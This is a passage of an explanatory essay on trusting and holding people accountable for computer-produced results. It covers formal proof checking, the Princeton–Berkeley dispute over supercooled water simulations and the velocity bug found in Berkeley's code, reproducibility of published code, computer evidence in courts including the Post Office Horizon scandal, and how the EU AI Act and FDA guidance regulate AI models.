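Appel and Haken's list had more than 1,000 arrangements, and they needed a computer for the third step. Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand. They worried about errors in the program and about the long arguments Appel and Haken had worked out themselves. Another team published a simpler proof in 1997 with 633 arrangements, but it still needed a computer.

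In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the proof, including the computer's part, in a proof assistant called Coq. A proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the final checking. Mathematicians could therefore trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to read and had been used for many other proofs, instead of a program written for this one theorem. This makes the chain of reliable processes that Durán and Formanek describe much shorter.

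The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it. AI systems can now write proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. If such a proof is complete, mathematicians do not need to know how the system found it or how often the system is wrong. If the system gives only an ordinary written proof, they have to read it for errors as they would a person's.

A checked proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, as long as the kernel and the computer work correctly, but the statement may not mean what people think it means. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because a natural number cannot be negative. Lean will accept a proof that *a* − *b* = 0 for natural numbers whenever *a* is smaller than *b*, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions carefully, but these are usually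 far shorter than the proof.

A proof can also establish that a theorem is true without satisfactorily explaining why. It is easy to see why some maps need four colours, because a region may have three neighbours that all border one another. The proof that no map needs a fifth relies on a separate calculation for each of 633 arrangements and offers no similarly simple reason.

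## Who answers for a result that nobody can fully explain?

A person can be accountable for a scientific result without being able to explain the tool that produced it. Accountability means having to give reasons for the result, correct it if it is wrong, and bear the consequences of the error. These duties require different amounts of understanding and often fall on different people.

### What each duty requires

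The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a journal or an oversight committee. The forum can ask the actor to explain and justify what she did, judge her answer, and sometimes punish her. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies this account to machine learning.

Scientists can sometimes justify trusting a result without explaining how the tool produced it. If a journal asks a biologist why she trusts a structure from AlphaFold 3, she can report how often the model has been right about similar proteins, which is a valid reason under computational reliabilism. Someone affected by a single decision may deserve more. A defendant wants to know why a program linked him to a crime, and a low average error rate doesn't explain that.

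Good evidence that a result is wrong is enough for a scientist to withdraw it. A test with a known answer can provide that evidence, as it did for the brain-imaging packages. But someone has to find the cause of the error before the tool can be repaired.

A company can pay compensation for a fault that none of its engineers can find, so bearing the consequences doesn't require understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with this kind of liability. Compensation helps the person harmed, but the same fault may harm someone else if nobody also has a duty to look for it.

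### The problem of many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. One reason was the problem of "many hands": when many people contribute to a system, it may be hard to tell who is to blame for a failure. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, describe four levels at which this happens:

- In a company or other institution, no one person makes all the decisions about a program.
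- Several groups write different parts of it, and they often add software from elsewhere.
- The program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable.
- A failure may come from the code, from the machine, or from the connection between them.

Suppose the thin patch on the radiologist's brain scan was false, and a medical study counted it as a sign of disease. The researchers chose the software package but did not write it. Its developers wrote the step that removes the skull from the image, but they relied on somebody else's mathematical library for cosines. The library's maintainers changed the last bit of a cosine but stayed within the accuracy they had promised. The scanner's vendor supplied the software that cleaned up the image, under a licence that may disclaim liability for errors. Each could truthfully say they had done what people normally expect of them.

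Machine learning involves even more people. Some choose the data, others decide how to measure success, and others train the network or monitor it in use. Many teams also start from a general-purpose network that another company trained. Cooper and colleagues think that company may share the blame for a harmful use if it did not say clearly what the network was suitable for. They still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

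Nissenbaum's three other barriers to accountability are that developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. She compares the computer to the bullet in a shooting, which causes the injury but which nobody holds responsible. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* applies her four barriers to a radiation machine whose faulty software contributed to massive overdoses in the 1980s.

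The excuse that errors are inevitable is more plausible for a trained network, because even a good one makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a network that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can attribute any single mistake to the expected 6%, but they can't explain an unlimited number of mistakes this way. In 1,000 independent cases, they should expect about 60 errors, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. If there are 100, bad luck is not a believable explanation, and the developers have to find out what has changed.

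### Responsibility by role

One answer to the problem of many hands is to decide in advance who is responsible. A ship's captain answers for the ship even if an engineer caused the accident. Cooper and colleagues note that an accountable person need not have caused the harm. A society may choose her because she can pay for the harm, can explain what happened, or holds a certain position in an organization.

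The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Levy (2024) objects that if this means being able to answer for the integrity and accuracy of the whole, often nobody in "radically collaborative" research can do it, because no single person understands both the paper's overall contribution and the work of every specialist behind it.

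Levy is right that an author often cannot answer every question herself. But the ICMJE defines accountability as making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about the work. An author can do this without understanding everything, as long as she knows whom to ask and can access the data and code.

Authorship also has other purposes, which can conflict with this one. *Against Authorship* gives the example of someone who contributed to a project but does not believe its results. She deserves credit for her work, but it would be odd to make her defend the conclusions. Journals could avoid the conflict by listing contributors separately from the people who answer for the paper.

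Assigning responsibility by role is unfair if the person responsible cannot prevent or investigate errors. An author who cannot inspect a vendor's program can only ask the vendor for help. A scientist checking another group's result may be in the same position, as happened in a long dispute about water.

### Two groups, one model of water

Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, though below about −40 °C it freezes almost instantly. In 1976, Austen Angell and Robin Speedy found that this supercooled water becomes much easier to compress as it gets colder. To explain this, the physicist Gene Stanley proposed in the early 1990s that water might have two liquid forms at low enough temperatures, one denser than the other, which merge at a "critical point". Water froze too quickly for anyone to check this directly, so researchers turned to simulations.

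To find out how many liquid forms simulated water has, they calculate its free energy *F* at each density ρ:

*F*(ρ) = −*k*_B *T* ln *P*(ρ),

where *T* is the temperature, *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant and *P*(ρ) is the probability that the water has that density. The lower the free energy, the more likely the density. A graph with two dips, or basins, means two liquids.

Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) describes how two groups got different results from the same model of water, called ST2. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found two basins. David Chandler and his graduate student David Limmer at Berkeley reported only one in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2011). They argued that other researchers had mistaken freezing for a change between liquids.

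The groups at first tried to solve the problem together. They agreed to test the same fixed arrangements of molecules to make sure they were using the same model. Limmer corresponded for months with Yang Liu, the student who had run the Princeton simulations. Relations worsened in 2012, when the Princeton group published new results before the two sides had reached agreement.

Chandler and Limmer's main explanation was that the Princeton runs were too short. If ice forms slowly, a simulation that stops early might show a half-frozen state that looks like a second liquid. The Princeton group hired Jeremy Palmer, who helped make its code three or four times faster, but longer runs still showed no sign of ice in the second liquid.

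In 2014, the group published stronger evidence. It calculated the free energy once by starting from the low-density liquid and moving towards ice, and again by starting from ice and moving towards the liquid. The two results agreed, whereas they should have differed if the second liquid had been unfinished ice. Five other ways of sampling the liquid states also gave two basins.

Chandler (2014) disputed the findings in *Illusions of phase coexistence*, partly because of the free-energy barrier between the two basins. When two liquids coexist, the barrier should grow with the area of the boundary between them, which scales as *N*^(2/3) for *N* molecules. The Princeton results for 192 to 600 molecules fitted this rule, but Chandler pointed out that they also fitted a straight line.

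Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues (2014) replied that their results only had to be consistent with the theory. They showed that Chandler and Limmer's own results for the freezing of another water model fitted four different powers of *N* equally well. Both objections were correct, but the simulations were too small for the barrier alone to settle the matter, and neither side could find the other's mistake, if there was one, by arguing about the results.

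### A request for the code

At a conference in Bristol in 2013, Chandler challenged Palmer to say what was wrong with the Berkeley simulations. Palmer, who had never seen the code, guessed that it contained a bug. He and Debenedetti asked for the code later that year, and Chandler and Limmer neither refused nor sent it.

The Princeton group announced in 2014 that it would publish its own code, hoping the others would do the same. Its requests for their code went unanswered for more than two years. In early 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts for his simulations were "freely available upon request". The Princeton group requested them again, appealed to the journal's editors, and finally received a working version.

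Palmer needed only about a week to pick out three or four places where a bug might be. Testing them took a few months. The error was in a technique called hybrid Monte Carlo, which the Berkeley group had used to speed up its simulations. The standard version works as follows:

1. The program gives the molecules random starting velocities. These must follow the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, which describes how fast molecules move at a given temperature.
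2. It simulates their movement for a short time.
3. It accepts the new arrangement with probability min[1, exp(−(Δ*K* + Δ*U*)/*k*_B*T*)], where Δ*K* and Δ*U* are the changes in kinetic and potential energy. If it rejects the new arrangement, it keeps the old one.
4. It repeats these steps many times.

The Berkeley program instead generated the starting velocities by picking pairs of molecules at random and swapping the velocities of their atoms. But molecules in ST2 are rigid, so their atoms cannot move independently, and the procedure did not account for this.

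Palmer, Poole and colleagues, in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*, report the effect at a target temperature of 300 K. The molecules' movement from place to place corresponded to about 597 K, and their rotation to about 3 K. A rigid molecule can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so its overall temperature is the average of the two:

(597 + 3)/2 = 300 K.

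Checking only the total kinetic energy would therefore have given exactly the right temperature, but checking movement and rotation separately would have revealed the error at once.

The simulated water behaved as if it were tens of degrees hotter than intended. That put it above the critical point, where only one liquid exists. Palmer's team ran the original Berkeley code and reproduced the published result, a single basin. Two basins appeared after they corrected the velocities and changed nothing else of substance. A conference summary, *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), adds that the corrected code agreed closely with two independent programs.

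### Limmer's defence

Limmer denies that he and Chandler were hiding anything. He told Physics Today that he was willing to share the code but had no time or staff to make it usable for outsiders. Debenedetti could pay people to clean up, document and test the Princeton code, whereas at Berkeley, Limmer said, "it was just me". This is difficult for a small group, and requiring researchers to share code without funding the work will often produce code that nobody else can run. But Palmer's team did not need polished software to find the error, and an untidy copy in 2013 might have saved years.

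Limmer also defends the method itself, saying that velocities don't in principle have to start in a specific way, because many schemes use artificial movements and still sample the right states. Palmer and colleagues agree that other starting distributions are possible, but point out that the rule for accepting a new arrangement then has to change. Limmer's general point is correct, but it does not justify the Berkeley code's method, because the code kept the standard rule.

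Chandler died in April 2017, two months after the Princeton group submitted its analysis. The *Journal of Chemical Physics* invited Limmer to respond, but his response did not pass peer review. Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues (2018) published their findings in April 2018 without a rebuttal. The published account of the flaw therefore comes from only one side of the dispute.

Other groups have independently found two liquids in ST2, which makes the result more credible. Smallenburg and colleagues made the bonds between the simulated molecules more flexible, until ordinary ice was less stable than either liquid and the water had no tendency to freeze into it. Two liquids still appeared. As the researchers gradually made the bonds rigid again, they could follow the same transition back to the original model.

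### What the code could not settle

Access to the Berkeley code settled why the two groups disagreed. It mattered less for deciding whether ST2 has two liquid forms, because the evidence that it does was already strong by 2014. It did not settle whether real water has two liquid forms, since ST2 reproduces some properties of water but gets many others wrong. Debenedetti told Physics Today that the end of the dispute had not brought that question any closer to an answer.

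An experiment has since come much closer. Physics Today's *Experiment closes in on a second critical point of water* (2026) describes how Anders Nilsson, Kyung Hwan Kim and colleagues used an infrared laser to melt amorphous ice, whose molecules are as disordered as those of a liquid. They then used an X-ray laser to measure the liquid in the microseconds before it froze. They inferred a critical point at about 210 K (−63 °C) and 1,000 times atmospheric pressure.

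MPI for Polymer Research's *X‐ray laser permits insights into anomalies of water* (2026) says the researchers have determined that the critical point exists. Physics Today is more cautious because the researchers could not measure how far one molecule's influence extends. That distance should grow without limit as water approaches such a point. Francesco Paesani, who simulates supercooled water, thinks the question is now how precisely scientists can describe the critical point, rather than whether it exists.

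### What journals require

Palmer told Physics Today that nobody could have reproduced the Berkeley algorithm from the published paper. Many journals now ask authors to share their code, but these policies don't always work. In 2018, Victoria Stodden and colleagues reported on 204 papers published in *Science* after it began requiring authors to provide data and code on request. They obtained the materials for 44% of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%.

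Even when authors publish their code, it often doesn't run. Sheeba Samuel and Daniel Mietchen (2024) collected computational notebooks, which combine code with text and results, from biomedical papers. They could install all the declared software for 10,388 of the notebooks. Only 1,203 of these ran without errors, and 879 reproduced the original results. The process was automated, so a person might have quickly repaired some of the others.

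Some organizations therefore run the code before publication. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose team does this for its journals, and the CODECHECK project issues a certificate when an independent person has run a paper's code and obtained its main results. These checks would catch a missing file or a wrong number in a table, but they would not have caught the Berkeley error, because the faulty code reproduced the published result.

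Rules on AI mostly concern who is responsible. Since 2023, the ICMJE has said that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors must disclose their use of such tools and remain responsible for everything in the paper, presumably including any analysis code an AI system wrote for them, whether or not they have read it. The rule does not require authors to explain how the AI system works. It gives them a strong reason to check the system's output but does not provide a method for doing so.

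### Software that others can review

Hinsen argues in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (2023) that publishing code is necessary but not sufficient, because almost nobody reviews scientific software in depth. Reviewers for the *Journal of Open Source Software*, for example, check whether a program is usable and follows good engineering practice, but are not expected to judge whether its results are correct.

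How easily someone can review a program depends, in Hinsen's view, on five characteristics:

- whether it serves many purposes or one specific project
- whether it is mature or still experimental
- how far users can inspect and change it
- how easily they can see what it is doing
- how much other software it needs

Programs for a particular field, such as protein simulation, are the hardest to review. They are too large for a journal's volunteer reviewers, but they usually have too few users to justify an expensive audit. They are also too specialized for computational reliabilism to help much. Hinsen thinks only mature software with many uses can build up a large enough record of checked results.

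He proposes different remedies for different kinds of software. Experts at a dedicated institution could regularly audit mature packages that many sciences use, though no scientific institution currently sees this as its job. Journals could review short scripts written for a single paper along with that paper, as a few specialized journals already do. Developers could attach explanations and worked examples to the code, and provide tools for inspecting intermediate results. One such tool could have displayed separate temperatures for the Berkeley molecules' movement and rotation.

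Hinsen's most radical proposal is to break up the large programs built for particular fields. Scientists would copy the parts they need, adapt them and treat them as part of their own project. Reviewers would have less code to read for each project. Responsibility for the code would also be clearer, because scientists could no longer say that it belonged to somebody else.

But corrections would spread more slowly. When AFNI's developers fixed the bug in their brain-imaging package, every user could get the correction by installing the new version. If hundreds of groups had made their own copies, each would have had to hear about the bug and fix it separately. Hinsen expects scientists to follow changes in other groups' copies the way they follow new papers, but he acknowledges that the tools for doing this do not yet exist and that nobody has tried the approach.

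### Source code in court

A criminal court has to reach a verdict, so it can't wait indefinitely for more evidence as a scientist who doubts a result can. In *New Jersey v. Pickett*, a murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a suspect. Its owner regarded the source code as a trade secret. In 2021, an appeals court ruled that the defence could examine the code, under a confidentiality order, before a judge decided whether the evidence was reliable enough to use.

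The ruling requires access but does not require an explanation. The difference matters because TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. At ten lines an hour, the rate its developer suggested, one person would need about eight and a half years of full-time work to read it all. But an expert may not have to read everything. Palmer found the suspicious parts of the Berkeley code in a week because he knew where people tend to make mistakes. In an earlier New York case, a defence expert who examined another DNA program found a step that discarded some of the data without telling the user.

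Other courts have been satisfied with evidence of performance. In 2012, a Pennsylvania appeals court accepted TrueAllele's results without the source code, reasoning that scientists can test whether a program is reliable without seeing how it works. This reasoning is a legal version of computational reliabilism and has the same weakness, because a program that is reliable for mixtures of two people's DNA may be unreliable for mixtures of five. Judges who rely on tests therefore have to ask whether the tests resembled the case before them.

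English criminal law has required even less. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The presumption contributed to one of the worst miscarriages of justice in British history. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran Post Office branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting. Much of the evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system that showed money missing from their branches. In 2019, a High Court judge found that Horizon had bugs that could cause such shortfalls, and that employees of Fujitsu, its supplier, could change branch accounts remotely. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in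 England and Wales.

In theory, a defendant could have overturned the presumption by producing evidence of a fault. But Fujitsu and the Post Office had the error records, and the defendant usually had only the figures on his screen, so the person with the least access had to explain the failure. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change how criminal courts treat computer records.

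In August 2025, a committee of judges and lawyers in the United States published for comment a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Under the rule, a machine's output presented without an expert witness would have to meet the same standard as expert testimony, which means it must rest on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would require proof of reliability but not an explanation of the machine or automatic access to its code, though a party might struggle to prove reliability while keeping everything else secret.

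### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act combines all three kinds of demand, mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. Once those rules apply, suppliers will have to state how accurate such a system is and make it clear enough for users to interpret its output. Regulators will be able to demand the source code if tests and documents are not enough to show that the system complies.

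The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them, such as one about a job or a loan. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could meet this duty by saying that a program ranked an applicant low and that a manager then rejected him mainly for lack of experience. The employer need not describe what happened inside the network, which its developers may not know.

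Most of this does not affect basic science, because the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A biologist who trains a network to study proteins has no duty under the Act to explain it. The exemption ends if a company later sells the same network to hospitals for diagnosis.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrates on performance. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance defines a model's credibility as evidence-based trust in its performance for a particular use. Under the guidance, a company should state the question the model will help answer, define the model's role, assess the risk, and then plan, carry out and document tests appropriate to that risk.

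The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a mistake would be. In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial patients are at low risk. Those patients go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. If nothing else informs that choice, the model needs very strong evidence to support it. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently, so the decision depends less on the model.

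The draft acknowledges that it can be hard to tell how a complex model reaches its conclusions. It asks companies to describe how they built and tested the model, but not to explain every output. It does not cover drug discovery, so a company can use AlphaFold 3 to decide which molecules to make without proving anything to the FDA about the model. The company still has to show in trials that the resulting drug is safe and effective.
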